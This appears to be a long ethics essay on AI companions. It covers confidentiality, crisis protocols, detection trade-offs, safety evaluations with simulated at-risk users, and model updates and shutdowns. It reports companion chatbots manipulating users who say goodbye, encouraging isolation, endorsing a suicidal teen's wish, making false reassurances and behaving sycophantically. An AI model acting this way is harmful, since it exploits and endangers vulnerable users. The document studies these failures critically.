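In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) report what 123 people in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands thought about robots that monitor older people at home. Some groups consisted of people aged 62 to 95, some of professional carers, and some of relatives and friends who provided unpaid care. The groups discussed four invented cases, two of which bear directly on confidences.

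Marie, 78, has ulcers that would heal better if she moved more, but she ignores her robot's encouragement and isn't honest with her nurse about how little she moves. Louis, 75, often falls. He usually gets up by himself, and he doesn't let his robot alert his family. After one fall, he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him.

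Some of the older participants thought the robot should tell Marie's nurse, and one said there was no point in having it otherwise. Others called this kind of monitoring "unethical" or "Big Brother-ish". Still, the groups of older people were the most willing to accept it, which surprised Jenkins and Draper because older people were the ones who stood to lose their privacy. One possible explanation is that the participants were unusually well disposed towards robots, since most came from the user panels of a European care-robot project. They were also talking about Marie, not themselves.

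People who accept a monitor may still want control over it. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people rated having control over a robot, and being able to switch it off for privacy, more highly than caregivers did. *Older Adults’ Perspectives of Smart Technologies to Support Aging at Home* describes forums where participants disagreed about whether a robot would give them more or less privacy than a human carer. A robot would be less embarrassing in the shower, for example, but one woman wanted to know who would be controlling it.

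People also disagreed about who should receive the information. Many of Jenkins and Draper's participants thought Louis's sons should make decisions about him, although his daughters-in-law did much of the caring. Some suspected that relatives who wanted to stop him gambling online were protecting their inheritance. But several participants, including older people, thought the family's interests counted too, since relatives had to sit with him when he was ill. A robot that reports to "the family" therefore takes sides in disputes that the family may not have settled.

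Jenkins and Draper argue that whether a robot may withhold information from health professionals depends partly on its role. A robot that is an extension of the healthcare team can legitimately report that Marie isn't moving, but if it is her companion, reporting her may destroy the trust it needs to be useful to her. They conclude that safety should take priority over companionship, partly because the evidence that companion robots help people was weak. They also want the people involved to agree on the terms before the robot arrives.

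Agreeing beforehand is good advice, but putting safety first is less convincing for a chatbot sold as a confidant, because its user never agreed to be monitored. Reporting can also defeat its own purpose. Once Marie knows that the robot tells her nurse everything, she has a reason to mislead the robot too. One of the professional carers suggested a better arrangement: Marie and her nurse look at the robot's print-out together, which would give the nurse the facts and let Marie explain them.

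### A crisis protocol, step by step

When a user might die tonight, there is less time for negotiation. Suppose a man who talks to his companion agent most evenings writes that his daughters would be better off without him. A crisis protocol has to respond to that message by getting him help.

The agent first has to detect whether there is an emergency, since the man may be thinking of suicide or may be worried about money. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale with five levels: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. Two of the six experts who reviewed the scale disagreed with its definition of early signs, the level where a message like his could easily fall.

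The language model may detect the danger itself, or a separate program may check each message. Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, does both. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the separate program didn't flag it.

The companion should then take the man seriously and ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, since so far it is only guessing. In the scheme that Liao and colleagues used, protective replies include listening without judgement, helping the user become calmer and encouraging contact with other people. Harmful ones include playing down the risk, offering the chatbot as a substitute for professional care and confirming a harmful belief. A companion that tends to agree with its user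 is especially dangerous here, because the man has just said that his family doesn't need him.

The companion should then refer him to somebody who can do more. It should give him a crisis line that works in his country, such as 988 in the United States, and help him use it. If it only pastes in the number and stops talking, he may feel that it wants to get rid of him.

Some protocols also involve people, such as a friend the user has chosen, trained staff at the provider or the emergency services. The student support app Alongside, for example, combines automated detection and crisis screening with human oversight. The companion should normally tell the user before it contacts anyone, unless doing so would put the user or someone else in greater danger.

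The provider needs a record of what the companion noticed, what it said and whom it told. Without one, the companion may greet the user the next evening as if nothing had happened, and nobody can find out why a warning failed. Because the record describes a personal crisis, the provider should restrict who can read it, delete it after a fixed period and never use it to decide what to sell the user.

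It is easy to have a protocol without knowing whether it works. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* found that all the studies it reviewed described safety features such as crisis detection and referral, but none had systematically measured harmful effects. Even good measurements can fail to show whether users are safer. In one conversation, the chatbot Ash calmed a user who felt an urge to self-harm but did not give a crisis number. The user later wrote that the conversation had made the urge go away. Stamatis and colleagues cautiously counted this as a failure, but their measure only shows whether a crisis number appeared on the screen.

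### The price of a false alarm

Detection always involves a compromise, because a program that reacts to more messages catches more people in danger and also disturbs more people who are fine. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a provider handles 100,000 conversations, and that in 1,000 of them the user really is at risk. It can set its detector in either of two ways:

| | Less sensitive setting | More sensitive setting |
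|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases caught | 90% | 98% |
| Share of other conversations flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Real cases caught | 900 | 980 |
| Real cases missed | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 990 | 4,950 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 48% | 17% |

The more sensitive setting catches 80 more people but also produces 3,960 more false alarms. That is about 50 false alarms for each extra person caught, so the setting is worth choosing only if missing someone is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

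How bad this is depends on what the alarm does. If it makes the companion ask, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?", a false alarm causes a healthy user a moment of awkwardness, and the provider should choose the more sensitive setting. If it sends the police to the user's home, 3,960 unnecessary visits could do a lot of harm, and some users would never confide in a machine again. Under a sensible protocol, the companion therefore asks the user a question on weak evidence and contacts other people only on much stronger evidence. The user's answer often strengthens the evidence.

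False alarms also accumulate over a long relationship. A healthy woman who talks to her companion every night for a year could expect about four on the less sensitive setting and 18 on the more sensitive one. By then she might ignore the question on a night when it mattered.

The calculation assumes that 1% of conversations involve real risk, which is about what Stamatis and colleagues found for Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The researchers' AI judge, which they used for auditing, had flagged all six, along with five others. Six cases are too few to show that the judge is reliable, and the result is compatible with it catching only 54% of such cases. People also use Ash specifically for their mental health, so real risk may be rarer in conversations with other companions. If only one conversation in 1,000 involved real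 risk, the less sensitive detector in the table would produce 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real.

A second safeguard can catch some of what the first one misses. In an audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the separate detection program had missed. The chatbot had given crisis information in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The results are encouraging, but four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the audit could find only cases that its own AI judge had flagged.

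### Tests with simulated users in danger

Outside researchers rarely see real conversations, so most test chatbots with invented users. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, had a researcher pose as a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a substance-use problem. The researcher talked to 15 companion chatbots and ten general assistants. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

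The general assistants recognised the need for further care in 90% of conversations, and the companions in 40%. The assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and the companions in 11%. The paediatricians gave the top rating for empathy to 93% of the assistants' conversations and 42% of the companions', so the companions' weaker safety did not come with greater warmth.

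Chatbots do much better when a user states the danger plainly than when the user hints at it, as teenagers often do. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that chatbots have improved significantly at answering explicit statements by simulated young people. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, all ten therapy and companion bots reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a depressed girl said that she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", three of the bots, including both companions, supported the idea.

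Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found a similar contrast in Replika. They simulated nine users with problems such as depression, trauma and eating disorders, and let each one get to know the companion before any risky subject came up. Overall, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, compared with 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to the same simulated users. None of Replika's replies were harmful when depressed users expressed active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9% were harmful when those users talked about withdrawing from other people. One reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." These last two percentages each come from only about 30 replies, and an AI model did most of the labelling, though it agreed with human labels in 87% of a sample.

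A filter for dangerous words would catch a man's suicidal thoughts but miss his withdrawal from his friends. If he has stopped seeing them because his companion agent told him he didn't need them, he will have fewer people to call in a crisis.

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the largest of these comparisons. It covered 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of the products in mid-2026. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours in each reply. The table gives the share of conversations that contained at least five harmful behaviours.

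| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character called a therapist did worst, though a user in trouble might well choose it for that title. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them, so noticing a crisis is not enough to prevent harm. Even the two safest models each produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half their conversations.

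GPT-5.5 and Gemini became safer when the simulated user moved from thoughts to plans, but the companion apps became less safe. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful behaviours per conversation. This looks worse than Juneja and Lomidze's results, but the two studies counted harm differently, and Replika may have changed between them.

The precise figures may be unreliable because the judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, no second judge checked its ratings, and the outside experts reviewed the definitions rather than the transcripts. The judge may also have responded more strongly to explicit plans. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Replika and Claude.

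All the simulated users in this test were in danger, so the test can't show how often a chatbot raises the alarm over someone who is merely sad. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test that also includes users at no risk. More tests should do this, because a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect score by treating everyone as suicidal.

### After the tenth message

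A chatbot that answers well at first may not keep doing so. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 simulated patients. Each conversation ended as soon as the model overstepped a boundary, for example by acting as the patient's doctor or suggesting that it was the patient's only support. The models overstepped after 9.2 turns on average when the patient followed a fixed script of growing distress, and after 4.6 when the patient adapted to the model's answers and pressed on any sign of weakness.

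The models most often failed by promising too much, with assurances such as "you will definitely be fine". No chatbot can know that this is true, and someone who believes it may not call for help. However, a frightened person wants to hear it, and withholding it may seem unkind after several refusals.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise found that a model's safety on the first turn doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in a long conversation. Many companion users reach even 20 turns in a single evening, and nobody has run a comparable test over a year of shared history and stored memories. A provider can also change the model at any time. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* therefore argues that companies should have to show, initially and after every major update, that their companions recognise warning signs and refer people to help.

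### Rescue by a system that can only speak

Most people think that anyone who can save a life with little risk or effort ought to do it. A text companion can't physically rescue or accompany anyone, but its provider can make sure that it urges the user to call for help, shows the number on the screen, suggests which neighbour might be at home, and keeps talking to the user until somebody arrives.

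The companion should also say plainly that it can't call anyone itself and that there may be no one reading the conversation. A user who tells her companion that she is in danger may feel that she has alerted someone. If she then waits for help that isn't coming, the companion has left her worse off than if she had had no companion to tell.

The position changes once a companion can make phone calls or send messages. If it recognises a heart attack and has a working connection to the emergency services, technical limits no longer excuse a failure to call for help. A provider that sells the companion to frail people who live alone can also be criticised for leaving the connection out. But every such tool also leads to real visits and phone calls when there is a false alarm, and gives users a reason to tell the companion less.

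A provider could limit both harms, as the example of Louis's falls illustrates. He doesn't want his family to rush over each time he falls, and they don't want him to lie on the floor for hours. He could agree in advance that the robot will ask whether he is all right and call one of them only if he hasn't answered or got up within 15 minutes. EthEl similarly waits to call the nurse about a missed tablet until the delay becomes dangerous. Louis would keep most of his privacy and could change the terms later.

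Suicidal users are a harder case, because they may refuse help only because of the crisis itself. When the danger is immediate and the user won't contact anyone, I think a companion that can call for help should do so, provided the user knew from the start that it might. That warning will discourage some people from confiding, but a false promise of secrecy would be worse, because they would discover the deception in a crisis, when they were least able to bear it.

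A threat to someone else further weakens the case for secrecy, since the person in danger hasn't agreed to the risk. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A dissenting judge feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and so miss treatment that might have prevented violence.

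A companion has less information than a therapist. It usually can't see the user's face or telephone a colleague, and many people use companions to write violent stories. So a trained person should read the conversation before anyone informs the police, unless the danger is too immediate to wait for that.

Designers of a companion's emergency alerts also have to consider who will receive them. A teenager's emergency contact may be the father she is afraid of, and telling him what she has said could put her in more danger than not contacting him. She should be able to choose another adult, and the companion should ask whether that person is still safe to call.

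## Goodbyes, updates and shutdown

Most conversations with a companion end because the user has something else to do. But the provider decides when to change the companion or close the service, and the user may find out when she next opens the app.

### When the user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23% of conversations in the records of three chatbots. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that she is about to leave while there is still time to stop her, and most of these apps earn more when people stay.

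To test how companion apps respond to goodbyes, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply. They did this 200 times with each of six apps. PolyBuzz replied with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

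The table shows how often each tactic appeared among the manipulative replies, some of which used more than one. The last two columns come from an experiment in which 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | What Jessie said | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
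|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hinting at something she will miss | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraining her, usually in role-play | 13% | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
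| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |
| None (a neutral goodbye) | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, but some of their messages were attempts to resist. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm.

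People stayed to hear the "one more thing" out of curiosity, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent after each tactic. Enjoyment didn't explain either effect. In a second experiment, people who received the "one more thing" reply didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who received a neutral goodbye. The tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

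A minute and a half is a small loss, but it could add up because a companion can say "Leaving already?" every night. A human host may say the same thing, but will eventually get tired and want the guest to leave. The experiments are also weak evidence about guilt, because the participants had only just met Jessie. Someone who has talked to a companion for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore.

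Complaints from users won't necessarily correct this. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of another 1,137 people one of the exchanges and asked what they would do. The needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it publicly. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, had no clear effect on either. A provider that dropped whatever its users objected to would therefore keep the tactic that worked best.

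None of this shows that anyone intended to manipulate users. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training, or from something nobody planned, and whether designers know about them. They take the absence of such replies on Flourish as support for the idea that a product's purpose affects its behaviour, but one app is weak evidence. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they also tested popular characters, whose writers may have wanted them to be clingy. Knox and colleagues mention one on Character.AI called "possessive boyfriend".

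Intent matters for blame, but a provider is responsible for stopping these replies even if it didn't intend them. It can check for them by sending its companion 200 goodbyes and reading the answers. The companion should say goodbye back unless the user's goodbye suggests that they are in danger.

### The Replika update

In February 2023, many Replika users found that companions they had known for months were suddenly behaving differently. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide. Companions that had returned users' advances the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or whether it would last, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide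 prevention services. About seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February of that year. The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

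Forum posts overrepresent people with something to complain about, and four times as many appeared each day after the update. But mood did not change similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the earlier update probably caused the change.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to what they call identity discontinuity, the feeling that the companion is no longer the same one. Philosophers and psychologists have found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by character, especially moral character. A companion that turns cold can therefore seem like a different one, even if it keeps its name, face and memories.

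They tested this by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. The users then rated how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | No way to go back | Option to restore the old companion |
|---|---|---|
| The companion has become cold | 51 | 39 |
| The companion hasn't changed | 8 | 16 |

The option to return to the earlier version helped people who imagined that their companion had turned cold, but it didn't remove the loss. When nothing had changed, the option made things slightly worse, perhaps because users began to suspect a difference they couldn't see. An imagined update that improved the companion's understanding of language also led to slightly more mourning than no update. These are predictions about imagined events, but they fit what Replika users wrote about a real update.

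### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

ChatGPT isn't sold mainly as a companion, but its users reacted similarly when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from the main interface. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English. One Japanese user said the old model had been "like a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning. Others complained only that the new model reasoned badly. The examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how common each reaction was.

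OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, though that is still a great many people on a service as large as ChatGPT.

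OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model remained available through the API, the interface programmers use to build their own software. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says organisations can keep selected older models for a limited time while they adapt their work to the new ones. It makes sense to give a business time to rewrite its procedures, but someone who has confided in a model every night for a year also needs time to adapt, and is less likely to know how to use an API.

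Users who campaigned under the name #Keep4o called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared several generations of GPT models, disputes that the newer ones were less empathetic. If the paper is right, the users may still have lost something, even if they misdescribed it. People can often tell that a voice on the phone isn't their sister's without being able to say how it differs.

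There is still little research on such losses, as *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes in its study of the campaign. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes the broadest evidence so far, a compilation of 30 disruptions on different companion platforms. Immediately after these disruptions, Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling. Several of these reactions were worse where users had little support through the change. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that how a provider makes a change matters as well as what it changes.

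### When the product closes

In 2013 Electronic Arts shut down Pet Society, a game in which people looked after virtual pets. Knox and colleagues report that players who still cared for their pets protested online. The pets depended on the game, however, and ended with it. Owners of AIBO robot dogs were in a better position when Sony stopped repairing them. They still had the dogs, at least until the dogs broke, and afterwards they had something to mourn, and some owners in Japan held ceremonies.

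A language-model companion is much more like the virtual pet. It usually runs on the provider's computers, so it stops answering when the provider stops paying for them. The provider may have good reasons to close, since companies run out of money and old software becomes expensive to maintain. It can hardly owe anybody a companion forever, but its obligations to users depend partly on what it led them to expect.

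### Lange's argument about control

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, thinks that something is wrong with most companions even before anyone updates them or shuts them down. Philosophers usually ask whether a companion has the qualities a friend needs, but Lange focuses on who controls the relationship. He thinks the provider controls it from outside.

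He sets out three conditions that he thinks any relationship must meet if it is to support the commitment, trust and reconciliation that people expect from a friend:

- **Independence.** What each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and not from an outsider's specifications. A friend's upbringing shaped her character, but the character is now her own and she can resist pressure to change it. The provider specifies a companion's tone and limits.
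- **Non-control.** Nobody outside the relationship can decide or change at will how either party behaves in it. The provider can do this with an update.
- **Non-substitutability.** No outsider can replace or discontinue either party while the relationship formally continues. A provider can put a new model behind the same name overnight, and the new model inherits the old conversations.

Companions fail all three because the provider has what Lange calls constitutive control. It determines how the companion responds, can change this without the companion's consent or resistance, and can end the companion's existence. A person's employer or therapist may have some influence of this kind, but nobody holds all three powers over another adult. The provider also uses these powers from outside the conversation, where the user can't confront it. She can tell her companion that it has become cold,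 though the companion didn't make the change.

Lange objects to combining this power with a design that invites people to rely on the companion as they would on a friend. The power isn't wrong in itself. Novelists have it over their characters, and calculator makers can change their calculators.

He argues for this in two steps. First, anyone who deliberately leads people to rely on them takes on obligations. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't escape those obligations by saying that she never formally promised anything. If her firm wrote the script she used, the firm has obligations too. Second, creating expectations that an arrangement can't support is a further wrong. Even if the firm gives proper notice and pays fair compensation, it shouldn't encourage clients to depend deeply on one adviser while keeping the right to move her whenever it likes.

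Lange calls the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it counts seriously against such a design, though other reasons may outweigh it. A companion that kept many isolated people alive might be justified, but its provider would still owe its users some protection.

### A commitment that nobody made

Of the three consequences Lange draws, the most important for the question of obligation is *normative hollowing*, in which the interaction elicits commitment but no agent inside it bears the resulting obligations. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she is getting divorced. The friend says she will be there for her and phones every few days. If the friend then ignores her for a month, the woman can complain, because the friend took on an obligation. When a companion agent says the same words, the woman may rely on them just as much, but the agent can't owe her anything. The provider can have obligations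 to her, but it never spoke to her and doesn't know about the divorce.

The second consequence is *displaced vulnerability*. A friend who knows about the woman's depression has probably told her secrets in return, and would have to face her after betraying her confidence. The provider controls what happens to the woman's disclosures but has neither constraint. It also helped create her vulnerability by designing a product that encouraged her to confide.

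The third is *structural irreconcilability*. A friend who betrays her could apologise, even if they refuse to. After an update, the companion can produce an apology but did nothing itself, and the provider can only apologise as a company addressing its customers. Lange thinks even reversing the update wouldn't be a reconciliation, because it would be another decision made from outside.

He thinks telling users about this doesn't solve the problem. He compares the arrangement to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words Christian uses to court Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and speaking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano.

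Lange is probably too quick to assume that users expect commitment from a companion. He says the design produces this expectation even in people who know what a companion is, because the design is meant to stop that knowledge from governing how they behave. This may be true of many Replika users, who described the update as a betrayal. But someone can enjoy a companion's questions about her knee without believing that it has promised her anything. A survey could investigate how many users expect commitment.

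### A carer with an employer

Many human relationships also have an outsider who makes the rules. An agency might send a carer to an old man, set her hours, forbid her to accept presents and move her to another client without asking him. This looks similar to a provider's control over a companion.

Lange discusses parents who set a nanny's duties, and his answer would also apply to the carer. The agency controls her job but not her character. It can ask her to be gentler, but if it wants someone with a different temperament, it has to send a different person. The old man will notice and know that one relationship has ended and another has begun. The carer can also have obligations to him and act on them by apologising, arguing with her manager, or phoning him after she has moved.

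This seems right, but it doesn't make his loss any smaller. He may miss her as much as a Replika user misses a companion, and he had no more say in the decision. An agency that trained its carers to win clients' affection and then moved them every few months would also be creating expectations it wouldn't meet, which is close to what Lange objects to in the financial firm. Unlike a companion, though, a human carer can refuse to follow the script.

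### A companion of one's own

Lange says that his objection wouldn't apply if someone ran a companion on her own computer and controlled all its settings, because no outsider could change the companion. This exempts fewer companions than it seems to, since many people who build their own use a company's model, which the company can still withdraw.

The truly private case is harder for Lange than he allows. The woman no longer has to fear an update, and nobody else controls what happens to her secrets. But when her companion says it will always be there for her, the commitment is still hollow, because nobody in the conversation except her can owe her anything. If anything, it is weaker than before, since she now has the provider's powers and can rewrite the companion whenever it annoys her.

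So the provider's control can't fully explain normative hollowing. It also happens partly because the companion isn't a moral agent, and Lange hopes to avoid relying on that kind of fact about the machine. His argument works better for the other two consequences, and for the question of who should be held accountable. A woman who runs her own companion has nobody to complain to, but nobody has let her down either, whereas a Replika user was relying on a company that had encouraged her to do so.

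### An update that removes a danger

A provider is sometimes obliged to change a companion. If it learns that its companion encourages suicidal users to withdraw from their friends, it should correct this at once, even if some users preferred the old companion. Lange can accept this, because the wrong he describes lies in the original design. On his view, an individual update may be harmless or even required.

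His remedies fit such cases less well. He suggests giving users advance notice of updates that change a companion's personality, and a period in which to opt out. If the companion is dangerous, notice prolongs the danger, and the people who opt out may be the ones most at risk. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, their protests are still good evidence that losing the model will hurt them, but not that the model is good for them.

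How a provider should make a change depends largely on whether it can remove the danger without altering the companion's personality. Replika's regulator was worried about children. Better age checks addressed that concern directly, but removing a feature from every adult went much further, and the company later restored it for its earlier users. Flattery is harder to deal with because it is part of the personality. When OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, the danger was the agreeableness itself, so users who had enjoyed it couldn't have kept it safely.

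In an emergency, a provider should act first, then immediately explain what it changed and why. The companion should be able to repeat this explanation when a user asks why it seems different. If it only replies "Let's change the subject", the user doesn't learn what happened, and the reply sounds like a rejection. The provider should also have to show that there was an emergency, because otherwise it could describe any cost-cutting change as a safety measure.

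### Notice, continuity and export

Lange ends with three design principles, which he thinks can reduce the problem but not remove it:

1. **Commitment calibration.** A provider shouldn't let its companion promise what the provider won't support. If it isn't prepared to stand behind "I'll always be here for you", it should design the companion not to say it.
2. **Policy guardrails.** Rules should separate the provider's commercial interests from its power over the relationship. He suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, mandatory notice, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures.
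3. **Continuity assurance.** A provider that implies continuity should offer some, through help with the transition when a service closes, advance notice of major changes and a way for users to take their history elsewhere.

He applies a weaker version to general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. A provider that can foresee people using its model as a companion should either design the model to discourage that use or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

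Not promising too much is the easiest of these measures, and it should start on the first day. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* similarly recommends that developers be clear about how long their systems will last. A user who knows that her companion may change or shut down can decide how much of her life to build around it. Because hardly anyone reads the terms of service, the warning should also come up in conversation.

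For changes that aren't urgent, 15 days seems short for somebody who has relied on a companion for years. A few months would give her time to tell friends or a therapist, try an alternative and have a last conversation if she wants one. But if a user has dementia, the provider should tell his carer and let the carer decide how to prepare him. Some people will find a long farewell more painful than a short one, and they should be free to leave early.

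A provider could offer continuity by keeping the old version available for a while, as Replika eventually did and as OpenAI does for organisations. This is reasonable if the old version is safe, but each version costs money to run and needs its own safety fixes. The provider could limit access to existing users and announce an end date.

A provider can let a user export her conversations and the companion's stored memories in a form that other software can read. These are worth having because they are a record of her own life. But as Lange points out, the record isn't the companion. A different model that reads the same memories may still be little like her old companion.

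Knox and colleagues go further and suggest contracts that oblige a closing company to publish its code. In the Ted Chiang story they use as an illustration, the owners of some digital creatures persuade the developers to release the source code, but only about twenty owners are left, and they can't afford the programmers to adapt it. Publishing a companion's code would also mean that nobody could correct or withdraw a version that turned out to encourage self-harm.

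A bankrupt company can't do any of this, so it needs to make arrangements while it still has money. Knox and colleagues mention insurance to keep the necessary computers running. A modest policy might pay for three months of service, a working export tool and someone to answer users' messages. It would add a little to the price of each subscription, and users would be paying for something they can't provide for themselves once the company has gone.

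## Who answers when a companion does harm

Suppose a care home gives each resident a talking companion. A start-up sells the companions and runs them on another company's language model. One resident tells her companion that she has felt dizzy since her tablets changed, and it replies that she'll soon get used to the new ones. She tells nobody else, and the next morning she falls and breaks her hip. The companion could have alerted the staff, but her son had switched off its alerts because they kept waking her.

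Everyone involved has an excuse, and if all the excuses are valid, nobody is responsible for the resident's broken hip. The model's developer has never heard of the care home, and nobody at the start-up wrote the reply. The home's manager doesn't understand language models, the son meant well, and the resident believed what she heard. The companion can't be held responsible because it isn't a moral agent.

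### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes this problem for machines that learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the instructions for use determine who has control. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

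A learning machine changes after it leaves the factory. In one example, Matthias imagines a version of AIBO, the robot dog, that learns to save its battery by galloping. It runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on, so perhaps nobody can justly be blamed.

Matthias describes how engineers gradually lose control over their machines. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find a mistake and correct it. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only check it by testing. A machine that also learns by trial and error while people are using it has to make some mistakes to improve. Matthias thinks that blaming people for these mistakes would be unjust, but that society won't give up such machines and therefore needs new moral practices and laws.

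This only partly describes a language-model companion. Nobody can predict its exact replies, and its memories of a user may change how it replies over time. But the underlying model usually stays the same between updates, so the provider can test it before release. The tests with simulated users in danger gave a rough idea of how often particular companions respond badly.

Matthias doesn't think such statistics help to settle who is responsible, because they can't guarantee that a machine won't make an error. He seems to dismiss them too quickly. A bakery that knows one loaf in ten thousand contains glass can't predict which customer will be hurt, but we would still blame it for selling the bread. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. A companion's provider makes the same kind of decision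 when it releases a product with known weaknesses.

### Is the gap a problem?

Some philosophers accept that there are responsibility gaps but don't find them troubling. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for AI if its makers reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as technology allows.

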